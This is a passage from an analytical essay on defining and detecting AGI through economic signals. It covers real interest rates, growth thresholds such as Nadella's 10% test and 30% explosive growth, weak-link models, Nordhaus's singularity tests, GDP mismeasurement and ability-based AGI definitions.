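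Caleb Maresca of New York University built a full model of this kind, and its abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In the model, AGI raises growth from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to almost zero and the extra return on shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. If Maresca is right, real rates could give a false negative even when investors fully expect AGI.

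In Caballero's model, AI also lowers interest rates, but for a different reason. The gains from AI go mainly to rich households, which save more of their wealth, and their extra savings push rates down even if nobody expects to become poorer.

Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron offer a third explanation in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. Faster growth would bring the American government more tax revenue and make its debt safer, so investors would accept a lower yield on it. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this explanation. If investors had come to see the debt as safer, the price of insurance against an American default should have fallen around the releases, but it showed no strong pattern.

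Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that yields fell around releases of closed models, which only their developers can run, but rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download. This might fit Maresca's account, since open models could spread the gains more widely, but it is harder to reconcile with the idea that any progress in AI lowers yields.

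### Uncertainty, new goods and poorly informed investors

Uncertainty lowers real rates because people save in case things go badly. Chow and colleagues allow for this by subtracting a term from the formula:

r = ρ + θ × g − ½ × θ² × v

Here v is the variance of growth, which measures how widely growth might vary around its average. Suppose people expect 10% growth, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Then v is 0.04, and with θ at 1 the real rate falls from 11% to 9%. For the rate to fall back to 3%, the standard deviation would have to reach 40 points a year. Ordinary uncertainty about AI is therefore unlikely to keep real rates low if people expect a boom, though less uncertainty is needed at higher values of θ. The investment company PIMCO nevertheless argues in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* that extra saving of this kind could lower real rates for some years, even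 if AI eventually raises growth.

Growth may also fail to make people want to save less. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can take different forms. If people expect AI to produce a treatment that will cost $500,000 in 2040 and add 20 healthy years of life, even those who expect to be rich have a reason to save today. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could break the link between growth and rates. Envy could also break it, because people who care only about how much they have compared with others have no reason to save less when a boom lifts everyone equally. In either case, the prospect of extinction would still raise rates.

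Another objection is that bond investors may know little about AI. According to Roytburg, a survey Halperin helped run found that most groups, from the public to AI researchers, expected AI to add about half a percentage point to growth. By his rule of thumb, that would add only about half a point to real rates. If these groups underestimate AI's effect on growth, real rates will be too low.

The usual reply is that better-informed investors could profit by betting against long-term bonds, and their bets would correct the price. They wouldn't have to wait for AGI to profit. If the 30-year real rate rose from 3% to 5.7%, an inflation-protected bond with a single payment in 30 years would immediately lose 55% of its value. But the bet pays only if other investors change their minds before those making it run out of money. The payoff is also unusually unattractive because it would come when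 people were about to become rich or die, so extra money would be of less use to them. It therefore seems that the market price could stay wrong for a long time even if a small group of investors were well informed.

### The rise in real rates since 2021

The 30-year real yield was −0.44% at its low in November 2021, according to Multpl. By late September 2026 it had risen about 3.4 percentage points, to 2.95%. Lange (2026) reported in *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* that ten-year inflation-protected bonds also yielded 2.95% in early December.

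This is a large rise, but real yields have been higher. A 30-year TIPS auction in October 2001 produced a real yield of 3.465%, according to Tipswatch. A yield of 2.95% is also close to the 3% that the formula gives for ordinary growth of 2%, with ρ at 1% and θ at 1.

Halperin attributed "some" of the rise to big technology companies' spending on data centres and chips, which is about 2% of GDP a year, but Roytburg's account gives no figure for AI's share. In March, Halperin had said that the rise since the pandemic was probably due to monetary policy (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). Tipswatch blames the increase during 2026 mostly on an inflation shock. If Tipswatch is right, the shock did more than raise expected inflation, because *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) found that most of the rise in 10-year yields since late February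 was in real rates.

Borrowing for data centres can raise real rates even if nobody expects AGI. The economist Tyler Cowen predicts that real rates will rise for a long time because an AI boom needs so much capital. Halperin mentioned a Meta bond issue of about $27 billion. Such borrowing shows that companies expect AI to be profitable, which is a much weaker expectation than 10% growth. Government borrowing competes for the same savings, so a larger budget deficit could also push up real rates and be mistaken for growing confidence in AI.

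Chow and colleagues reply that transformative AI would affect interest rates enough to outweigh all other influences. This is convincing for growth of 30%, but less so for smaller changes. Under Halperin's own rule, growth of 5% instead of 2% would raise rates by only about three points, and other forces have probably accounted for most of a 3.4-point rise in five years. Halperin told the Mercatus Center that growth of 5% would be "astounding" but hard to detect in interest rates.

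## Growth rates as a threshold

Real interest rates reflect how much growth investors expect, but a growth test is met only once the growth happens. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, proposed the best-known version. In *Satya Nadella*, Patel's podcast interview from February 2025, he dismissed AI companies' own AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said, "The real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%." At the time he was offering growth as a replacement for AGI. Later that year he made it a test of AGI, telling a meeting of the investment firm Madrona that AGI will have arrived when the developed world is growing at 10%, according to GeekWire (2025). For comparison, the American economy grew by 2.8% in 2024.

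At the time, Microsoft had rights that a declaration of AGI could end, so Nadella had a commercial reason to prefer a demanding test. But an attraction of his test is that no AI company can pass it alone, because customers across the economy have to produce more with the AI they buy.

### What each threshold marks

Nadella left it unclear whether he meant growth before or after inflation. In the February interview he listed "10%, 7%, developed world, inflation-adjusted, growing at 5%". The difference matters because American GDP, not adjusted for inflation, grew by more than 10% in 2021, and nobody took that as a sign of AGI. The test is only useful if it refers to growth after inflation, and even then his threshold could be 5% or 10%.

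Benjamin Mann of Anthropic also mentioned 10% growth, but for the whole world and as a sign of superintelligence. In *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann* he said that "something really crazy must have happened" if world GDP grew by more than about 10% a year, compared with about 3% in 2025. He went on to imagine world output doubling every year, which would require 100% growth. At 10%, doubling takes about seven years.

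Researchers who study "explosive growth" usually set the threshold at 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, require world output in one year to exceed its previous peak by 30%. Using the previous peak excludes recoveries. If a disaster cut world output from 100 to 70 and output then returned to 100 within a year, growth would be 43%, but output would still be below the 130 required.

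In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, deliberately avoided the term AGI and instead defined *transformative AI* as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Such an AI could lack many human abilities. His definition sets no growth rate, although Chow and his co-authors later used the 30% threshold in their definition of transformative AI.

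| Proposal | Condition | What it marks | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadella, later in 2025 | The developed world grows at 10% | AGI | 7.3 years |
| Mann | The world grows at more than about 10% | Superintelligence | 7.3 years |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | World output beats its previous record by 30% | Explosive growth | 2.6 years |
| Karnofsky | A transition on the scale of the industrial revolution | Transformative AI | None given |

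Economic historians generally put British growth during the Industrial Revolution below 3% a year, so Nadella was wrong to say that 10% "may have been the peak of the Industrial Revolution". The period would have failed his test. It was revolutionary because growth rose from almost nothing and then continued for generations. An AI could match the Industrial Revolution, and so meet Karnofsky's definition, without growth ever reaching 10%.

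### A workforce that companies can build

Companies can buy more machines but cannot manufacture more workers to run them, so each extra machine tends to help less than the last. AI that could do any worker's job would remove this limit, because companies could then build workers as they build machines.

Erdil and Besiroglu add research to this argument. In their model, output is

Y = A × K^β,

where K is everything that investment can build, including AI workers, and A is the level of technology. Suppose the economy doubles K. If β is 1, output doubles too, and the extra output can pay for twice as much research. New ideas get harder to find, so twice the research does not double A. One estimate for the American economy implies that it raises A by a factor of 2^0.32, or about 1.25. Doubling the inputs therefore multiplies output by 2.5, which can pay for more than another doubling, and growth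 speeds up. This works as long as β + 0.32 is greater than 1, so β can be as low as 0.68.

A similar loop may have run for most of history, when more food supported more people, who had more ideas, which produced more food. It broke around 1900, as richer families had fewer children. Tom Davidson argued in 2021 that AI could restart the loop. Erdil and Besiroglu report that he tentatively put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30% if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

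Explosive growth may not even need new ideas. In another of their models, technology stands still and companies simply keep building AI workers. Output then grows by more than 30% a year if

c ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7),

where c is the cost of enough computing to replace one worker and s is the share of output that the economy invests. They estimate c at $15,000, assuming that a human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. The economy would then have to invest only about 20% of its output, which is ordinary for a Western country.

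But if the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, which is also within the range of estimates, c is $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Cheaper computers could solve this problem. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a halving of hardware prices every 2.5 years, which would make hardware ten times cheaper in a little over eight years. But their figure for c leaves out robots and assumes that enormous demand for chips would not raise chip prices. In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu thought that all the world's computers could run at most 100 million such workers.

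### Weak links

Economists who expect slower growth usually reply that output depends on the tasks AI can't do, which they call weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) explains the idea with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber seals brittle. Better engines would not have saved it. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) gives an example closer to office work, in which computers invert matrices very quickly but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

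Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI. When a task becomes cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on it, so making it even cheaper matters less. The economy then depends increasingly on whatever has not improved, which economists call a Baumol effect. In their model, growth can stay ordinary even when machines do nearly all tasks, but it can explode if AI takes over every task in both production and research.

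The American record fits this account fairly well. Conversable Economist reports Charles Jones's observation that income per person has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but growth has not sped up. Perhaps growth would have fallen below 2% without all those inventions.

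A simple example shows how far weak links can hold growth back. Suppose a country makes only one product, each unit requires 100 one-hour tasks, and no task can replace another. With 1,000 hours of labour, the country makes 10 units. Machines then take over 50 of the tasks at no cost. Each unit now takes 50 hours of labour, so the country makes 20. Automating half the tasks has only doubled output, even though the workers moved to the other tasks without any trouble.

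Ten years of growth at 10% multiply output by 2.59 (1.1^10). If no tasks were automated at the start, the labour in each unit of output would have to fall from 100 hours to 38.6, so 61% of the tasks would have to stop needing labour within the decade. Another ten years at 10% would require automating only 24% more of the original tasks, and the ten years after that only 9%.

The same arithmetic means that fast growth comes late. If machines take over one of the 100 tasks each year, output grows by 1% in the first year and by 2% about halfway through. Growth first reaches 10% with the 90th task and passes 30% with the 97th. Erdil and Besiroglu use this pattern to argue that even slow automation could end in explosive growth. The pattern also means that a country could automate most of its work and still be decades from passing Nadella's test.

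Tasks can usually replace one another to some extent. If f is the share of tasks that still need people and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, making the rest free multiplies output by

(1/f)^(1/(1 − σ)).

| σ | Tasks that must become free for ten years at 10% | For ten years at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 61% | 93% |
| 0.3 | 49% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 73% |

### What free office work would add

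Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a σ of 0.3 and calculate that an unlimited free supply of software, which makes up about 2% of American GDP, would add less than 2% to output. If AI did all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, with infinite productivity, output would rise by only 18%.

The formula above gives 78% for the same case. The figures differ because Jones and Tonetti hold the amount of work in all other tasks constant, so the office workers whom AI replaces produce nothing afterwards. To reach 78%, all of them would have to find equally valuable work elsewhere, such as in building or nursing. The actual figure would presumably be somewhere in between.

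A gain of 18% spread over ten years adds about 1.7 percentage points a year to growth, and a gain of 78% adds about 6. With ordinary growth of 2%, total growth is roughly 4% or 8% a year. An AI that did all the country's office work for free could therefore fail Nadella's test, even though it would have most of the abilities that *A Definition of AGI* requires. It could pass if the change took only five years and workers moved quickly, or if the AI also sped up research, an effect this calculation leaves out.

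Jones and Tonetti include research in their longer simulations. If machines keep improving as they have in American private business, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be at a constant growth rate. But if machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and comes close to 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

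In the slower simulation, growth over the next 75 years is almost the same whether machines eventually do every task or people always keep 3% of them. An observer could not tell from this century's growth figures which outcome to expect.

The simulations rest on uncertain measurements. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate when each of a long list of tasks passed from people to machines, an exercise they call a "heroic measurement". From these estimates, they calculate that machines in private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

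The value of σ is also disputed. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87, which would make weak links much less of an obstacle. But those estimates measure how easily firms substitute capital for labour. Jones and Tonetti point out that this differs from substitution between tasks, because firms can also respond to high wages by automating more tasks.

Land, energy and regulation could also limit growth. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about 1,000 times as much energy as people use, and that towns and cities cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. They think this leaves room for output to grow a hundredfold even with no gains in efficiency, enough for more than 17 years of growth at 30% a year. They also doubt that governments could hold back such a valuable technology for decades. England banned the export of textile machinery and the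 emigration of skilled workers from the 1780s, but smugglers got both out, and it had repealed the bans by the 1840s.

Slow automation seems a stronger objection. Erdil and Besiroglu note that output could rise 10,000-fold without explosive growth if the rise took 80 years. Growth would then average 12% a year, which would pass Nadella's test but not theirs.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

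In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a 2015 working paper, the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that would appear before growth became explosive. In an economic singularity, improvements in computing and AI feed on one another until growth rises rapidly, and he set the threshold at 20% a year. He derived most of his tests from a model in which computers and other information capital can readily replace labour. When the elasticity of substitution between the two (σ) is 1.25 and capital becomes 10% more productive each year, growth in the model becomes explosive after about 70 years.

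He applied seven tests to American data that mostly ended between 2012 and 2014.

| Sign of a singularity | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People spend a growing share of their money on goods that get cheaper fast | The share fell slightly | Failed |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014 and did not speed up | Failed |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | It rose by nearly half a percentage point a year after 2000 | Passed |
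| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | The yearly fall slowed from 1.5% in the 1990s to 0.5% | Failed |
| Capital grows much faster than output | It grew more slowly | Failed |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Software rose from almost nothing in 1960 to 1.6% in 2012 | Passed |
| Wages rise faster and faster | Yearly growth slowed from 2.0% in the 1990s to 1.1% | Failed |

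Even the two tests that passed implied a long wait. In the model, growth reaches 20% when capital's share of income passes 80%, which would happen around 2100 if the share kept rising at its pace since 2000. Information capital would take more than a century to become dominant. In a later version of the paper, Nordhaus (2021) still concluded that the singularity was not near.

Some of these tests depend heavily on Nordhaus's model. In Jones and Tonetti's central simulations, capital's share of income settles at around 37% while growth accelerates, so a singularity could approach without meeting the test based on capital's share. Anton Korinek fears that wages might also fall as growth takes off. Nordhaus acknowledged that the productivity test has a problem too, because productivity growth can speed up for reasons unrelated to computing.

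Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates the exercise every month with 12 indicators. The lab compares each one with the range that earlier trends would predict. A result in the top 5% of that range counts as strong evidence of an AI-driven transformation, and one in the next 15% counts as mild evidence. The results on 1 July 2026 were:

| Evidence | Indicators |
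|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information equipment's share of all equipment; software's share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output; two measures of productivity growth; energy use; two measures of how far machines make goods without labour |

The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation". Six out of 12 indicators is more than chance would usually produce if the indicators were independent, but they overlap a good deal. The two strong ones were already rising before modern AI, and the lab's method counts their continued rise as evidence.

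The most informative of the neutral measures may be the share of each dollar spent on electronics that pays for capital rather than labour, counted across the whole supply chain. If that share reached 100%, machines would be making electronics without people, and companies could build workers as they build machines. The share has been flat or slightly falling.

### What GDP leaves out

Growth might also speed up without appearing in the statistics, because free services add nothing to GDP. Suppose a million households each pay a lawyer $500 for a will, and then a free chatbot starts writing equally good wills. The $500 million in legal fees disappears from GDP. If the lawyers move to other work of equal value, GDP returns to its old level. The country now has both the wills and the lawyers' new work, but the statistics show no growth.

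Free services to businesses are less of a problem for measuring GDP. If an airline uses a free chatbot to fill more seats, its extra output counts in GDP. Nordhaus found that businesses bought 77% of information technology in 2002.

Falling prices are harder to account for. If statisticians overlook an improvement in quality, they overstate inflation and therefore understate growth. They also tend to add new products to their price indexes late, after much of the early fall in price, as happened with mobile phones.

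These errors have been small so far. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a study that found counting free content would have raised American growth by about 0.03 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2014. Nordhaus's estimates are similarly low, but his working paper seems to contain two mistakes. He supposes that statisticians miss improvements of 10% a year in consumer technology that makes up 2.5% of GDP, which would add 0.25 points to growth, but he gives the figure as 0.025. He also values people's free time online at $135 billion a year, but his stated assumptions give about $400 billion, or roughly 0.1 points of growth a year over two decades.

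Even with both corrections, the missing growth comes to less than 0.4 percentage points a year. To report 3% growth in an economy growing at 10%, statisticians would have to miss about 20 times as much.

GDP is not meant to measure benefits to users. A cheap drug that saves someone's life adds only its price. Conversable Economist suggests that AI's effects on health, possibly including several more decades of healthy life, could matter more to people than its effects on growth. An AI that achieved this would change the world but might fail every test in this section. Nordhaus warns against trying to add such benefits to GDP, because counting the full value of water, for instance, would mean putting a price on not dying of thirst.

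### Growth of 10% without AI

Poor countries can grow very fast by adopting technology that already exists elsewhere. China sustained growth of around 10% a year and reached about 15% in its best years, as Erdil and Besiroglu note, and Japan grew at about 10% a year in the 1960s. Countries that already use the latest technology can't grow this way, which is a good reason to limit the test to the developed world, as Nadella did at Madrona.

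Rich countries have also passed 10%, for other reasons. American output grew by more than 15% a year from 1941 to 1943, as factories and workers left idle by the Depression went into war production. Ireland's GDP jumped by about a quarter in 2015, largely because multinational companies moved valuable patents and other assets there on paper. Guyana's economy grew by more than 60% in 2022 as new offshore oil fields came into production.

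These booms were all local. The world has not come close to 10% growth in any year since the Second World War, so a worldwide test is much less likely than a national one to give a false positive. Several years of 10% growth across the world would be strong evidence that something new had happened, but would not show that one system had general intelligence, because many narrow programs might have the same effect.

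Building data centres also counts towards GDP, whether or not the AI in them is useful. Wachter and Wachter put the five largest American technology companies' investment in 2025 at $380 billion, about half the forecast for 2026. The forecast increase equals roughly 1.2% of the American economy, which is about $31 trillion. That is an upper limit on what these companies' spending directly adds to American growth, because they build some data centres abroad and import many of the chips.

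Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If the five companies spent the same amount in 2027 as in 2026, their direct contribution to growth in 2027 would be zero. Lifting American growth from 2% to 10% through investment alone would require yearly spending to rise by about $2.5 trillion in the first year and by more in the next.

### American growth and productivity in 2026

American output grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Growth averaged about 2.1% over that quarter and the three before it, close to the historical norm and far below any of the proposed thresholds.

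A single quarter's growth rate would make a poor test because growth can change sharply between quarters and revisions can be large. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026) reports that growth fell from 4.4% in the third quarter of 2025 to 0.7% in the fourth. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) put second-quarter growth at 1.5%, but by October that figure had been revised to 2.2%.

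AI's effects might show up sooner in productivity, and some economists think they already have. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, argues that productivity follows a J-curve when firms adopt a new technology (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). Firms first spend time and money reorganising their work, which holds measured productivity down, and they get the benefits later. *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*, published by The Decoder, reports his estimate that American productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, almost twice its ten-year average, and notes that he co-founded an AI consulting firm.

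*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, disputes this. Productivity is output per hour worked, so it can rise because output grows or because hours fall. The 1990s boom came mainly from growing output, but CSIS finds that the recent rise comes from falling hours, as the 2009 rise did. By July, Brynjolfsson's own lab was classifying productivity growth as neutral evidence.

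AI may also have been doing too little work to show up in growth figures. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that generative AI played a part in only 5.7% of American working hours in mid-2025. Even if it had doubled what people produced in those hours, the result would have been a one-time rise in total output of less than 6%.

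### What economists and AI researchers expect

Economists' forecasts for the next decade are mostly low but vary widely. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points to annual productivity growth, and a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who changed some of his assumptions and got 0.7 points. AI researchers as a group may not be much more optimistic, since they expected about half a point in the survey that Basil Halperin helped run.

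Other forecasters expect much faster growth. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a response to Jones, Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, because he thinks automation will happen sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds that widespread automation will lead to explosive growth by 2100. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces most of the disagreement to weak links, which economists regard as serious constraints on growth.

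The next few years should provide some evidence. In Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation, growth starts at 4.2% and passes 6% by 2030, so American growth of about 2% is already well below it. The economy would look much as it does now whether it was on the slower path or automation was about to speed up.

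## Can an economic outcome define intelligence?

Growth of about 2% a year fits a world in which no AI comes close to human ability. It also fits a world in which a laboratory has built AGI and hardly anyone has put it to work. The main objection to defining AGI by its economic effects starts from this ambiguity, and it rests on two premises:

- Whether a system has general intelligence depends only on what it can do.
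- The same abilities can go with very different economic outcomes.

If both premises are true, the outcome can change while the intelligence stays the same. In that case, an economic outcome can't define general intelligence but might still be evidence of it.

### Two countries with the same system

Imagine two countries, Norland and Sorland, with equally large workforces and identical data centres. Each owns a copy of one AI system that can do any office job as well as a trained person. Norland bans it from paid work, while Sorland lets anyone buy its services. Ten years later, their figures might look like this:

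| | Norland | Sorland |
|---|---|---|
| Score on any test of the system's ability | The same | The same |
| Yearly growth | 2% | 12% |
| Share of adults in work | 60% | 45% |
| Yearly profit from selling the AI's work | Nothing | $120 billion |

By Satya Nadella's threshold of 10% growth, Sorland has AGI and Norland does not, even though their copies of the system are identical. Norland's copy would count as AGI some years after the country lifted its ban, with no change to its code, and Sorland's would no longer count if Sorland introduced a ban.

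People judge human ability separately from earnings. A surgeon who moves to a country that doesn't recognise her licence may end up driving a taxi for far less money, but people would still consider her able to operate.

Norland shows that a system can have the ability without producing the economic outcome. An economy could also reach that outcome without such a system, since Sorland might have reached the same figures with a thousand narrow programs.

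Developers need feedback from real use, which complicates the example. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts Waymo's self-driving cars, which took some 20 years and painstaking field trials, with AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. Norland's system has no paying customers to learn from, so it would probably fall behind. The example still works if Sorland sends Norland every new version. But ability and use clearly influence each other, which is one reason why use can be evidence of ability.

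A defender of economic definitions can also reject the premise about ability and say that "AGI" describes an economy, just as "industrialised" describes an economy rather than a particular steam engine. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor read OpenAI's Charter roughly this way. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, they argue that outperforming people at most valuable work is "a property of the state of the world". For example, whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. They expect society to refuse, so the AI couldn't do the researcher's job however capable it was.

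The surgeon example suggests that this reading goes too far, because being unable to do something is different from not being allowed to do it. The reading is consistent, but it means that "GPT-6 Astra is AGI" no longer makes sense, since Astra is a model and not an economy. Jensen Huang and the researchers who disagreed with him were arguing about what software can do, and a definition that applies only to economies can't settle their disagreement.

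### What would happen under free use

The more common solution is to say that the test concerns what would happen if people could use the system freely. Many ordinary words, such as "fragile", work this way. A wine glass packed in foam is fragile because it would break if someone dropped it, even if nobody ever does. Norland's copy would then count as AGI too, because it would transform the economy if the ban ended.

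This answers the twin-country case but makes the test much harder to apply. Norland's statisticians can't look up what growth would have been under a different law. They would have to test the system's ability to do various jobs, then use an economic model to predict the consequences. In Norland, the test therefore loses its attraction, which was that it used numbers accountants and statistical offices already produce.

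"Free use" also leaves much unspecified. Suppose each country has 10 million workers. If its data centres can run 100,000 copies of the system, and each copy does one person's work, free use adds 1% to the workforce. If they can run 10 million copies, it doubles the workforce. The definition therefore has to fix the number of chips, wages, the price of electricity and the number of rival systems. Once these are fixed, the result depends almost entirely on what the system can do, so the condition becomes a test of ability scored in dollars. Nils Nilsson turned his employment test into a test of ability in much the same way.

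The conversion isn't quite complete, because running costs still matter. Suppose two firms run identical copies of an AI system, one on new chips at $2 an hour and the other on old chips at $60 an hour. Few employers would pay for the expensive copy, but it gives the same answers, so it would be odd to call it less intelligent.

### Definitions that look only at ability

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, recommend calling a system AGI if it can demonstrably do the required tasks well enough, even if nobody has released it. They argue that requiring deployment would add legal, social, ethical and safety obstacles that are not technical. They see some merit in the definition in OpenAI's Charter, because economic value is a possible measure that doesn't depend on how a system works inside. But they doubt that it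 covers everything intelligence includes. Artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, for instance, may have no clear price, although some of their value shows up indirectly in books and in the success of chief executives.

Their scale has five levels above "No AI". A "Competent AGI" performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. "Expert" requires the 90th percentile and "Exceptional" the 99th. In 2023 they put ChatGPT at the lowest of the five levels, "Emerging", and thought OpenAI's definition of AGI was closest to "Exceptional AGI".

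*A Definition of AGI* takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on human ability tests. It gives ten abilities equal weight, and an AI has to match a well-educated adult in all of them. GPT-5 scored the full 10% for mathematics and for reading and writing, but nothing for storing long-term memories. (That was in 2025, so it says little about the best models now.)

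The team rejects economic value as a criterion because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions. Its members include Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who looks for AI's effects in payroll and productivity data. The team uses the term "Replacement AI" only for systems so good and cheap that they make human labour economically obsolete, and says such systems could arrive before or after AGI.

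In a 2026 framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition. They want to give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The resulting profile would show what percentage of people the AI beats in each faculty. But good tests are scarce for several faculties, including learning and attention, and Kahn reported that DeepMind was offering $200,000 in prizes for new tests.

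| | Morris and colleagues | *A Definition of AGI* | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI must do | Most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | Tests of ten abilities | Tests of ten faculties |
| Whom it must match | Adults who have the skill | A well-educated adult | Adults with at least a secondary education |
| Pass mark | The median, for "Competent AGI" | 100% | The median in all ten, as Kahn reads it |

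If people's scores in the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would beat the median in all of them (0.5^10). People who do well in one faculty tend to do well in others, so the real share is higher, but most adults would still fail a test of general intelligence that required this.

These definitions also leave open what counts as the system. *A Definition of AGI* warns that developers use "capability contortions", such as giving a model enormous amounts of text to read each time because it can't form lasting memories. Burnell and colleagues would test the system together with its built-in tools, but admit that this resembles calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) says that definitions modelled on human ability tests also don't state whether performing well when prompted is enough.

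Every definition of this kind has to decide how much each ability counts. One can write the score as

score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ,

where vᵢ is how well the system does on task or ability i, and wᵢ is the weight of that item. *A Definition of AGI* sets every weight at 10%. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) instead measures progress by a score that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter devised, which covers all tasks a computer could in principle perform. A task's weight in their formula is 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. Simple tasks therefore count for most, and each extra bit halves the weight. Nobody can calculate K in general, so the score is hypothetical.

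A jobs test can have the same form, with pay as the weight. An economic test of ability then differs from the others mainly in its choice of weights, and nobody has shown that one choice is correct. *A Definition of AGI* accepts that other weights could be reasonable. This weakens the complaint that economic tests of ability are arbitrary, but it doesn't support a definition based on what has happened to the economy.

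### What a test of ability can miss

A high total score can hide a serious weakness. *A Definition of AGI* gives the example of an AI that scores 90% but has no long-term memory. It would have a kind of amnesia, which an employer would soon notice.

Exams designed for people can also fail to test what a machine can't do. Davis, in *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, describes a program that could answer an exam question about melting iron but might not be able to say whether a watermelon can be folded. (Current systems answer this easily.) Customers using a system come across weaknesses that no examiner thought to test for.

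Rare errors show the same advantage. Suppose an AI makes a disastrous mistake on one invoice in 10,000. A test with 500 invoices would miss the problem 95% of the time (0.9999^500). A company that processes a million invoices a year would see about 100 such mistakes, and would presumably stop using the AI.

The ten faculties of Burnell and colleagues also leave out two things that matter to a buyer: how fast a system responds, since that depends partly on its hardware, and how it tends to behave, such as how willing it is to take risks.

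### The slow route from ability to effect

Narayanan and Kapoor have the best-known account of why abilities can run far ahead of economic effects. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, divides the process into four stages:

| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Large language models |
| Products and applications | An AI code editor |
| Early adoption | Individuals use it to create simple apps |
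| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation |

Each stage has its own delays. A company may take years to turn a model into a dependable product, and workers then have to learn how to use it. Adaptation can be the slowest stage because it may require new laws or a different division of work between organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. Even easy changes can take time. They report that hardly anyone used ChatGPT's "thinking" models until GPT-5 began switching to them automatically, nearly a year after OpenAI released the first one.

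They argue that better AI will not remove these barriers, because most of them lie outside the software. They therefore expect economic effects to take decades even if abilities keep improving quickly. They add that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should affect whether people agree with them.

Radiology, which Huang also used as an example, fits their account. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has 55% more radiologists than in 2016. But radiologists do more than read scans, so the models may have lacked some of the abilities the job requires. These figures therefore don't prove that hospitals kept AI from doing a job it was fully able to do.

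The main reply is that slow diffusion is a feature of tools, and AGI would be more like a worker. Factories had to rearrange their machines to benefit from electricity, but they can hire a skilled immigrant without changing anything. The immigrant asks questions, reads the manual, learns the local habits and is useful within weeks. An AI with the full range of human abilities should be able to do the same, and its owner could copy it once it had learned. An economics professor who commented on *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* complained that fellow economists typically assume, without saying so, that AI will always be a tool.

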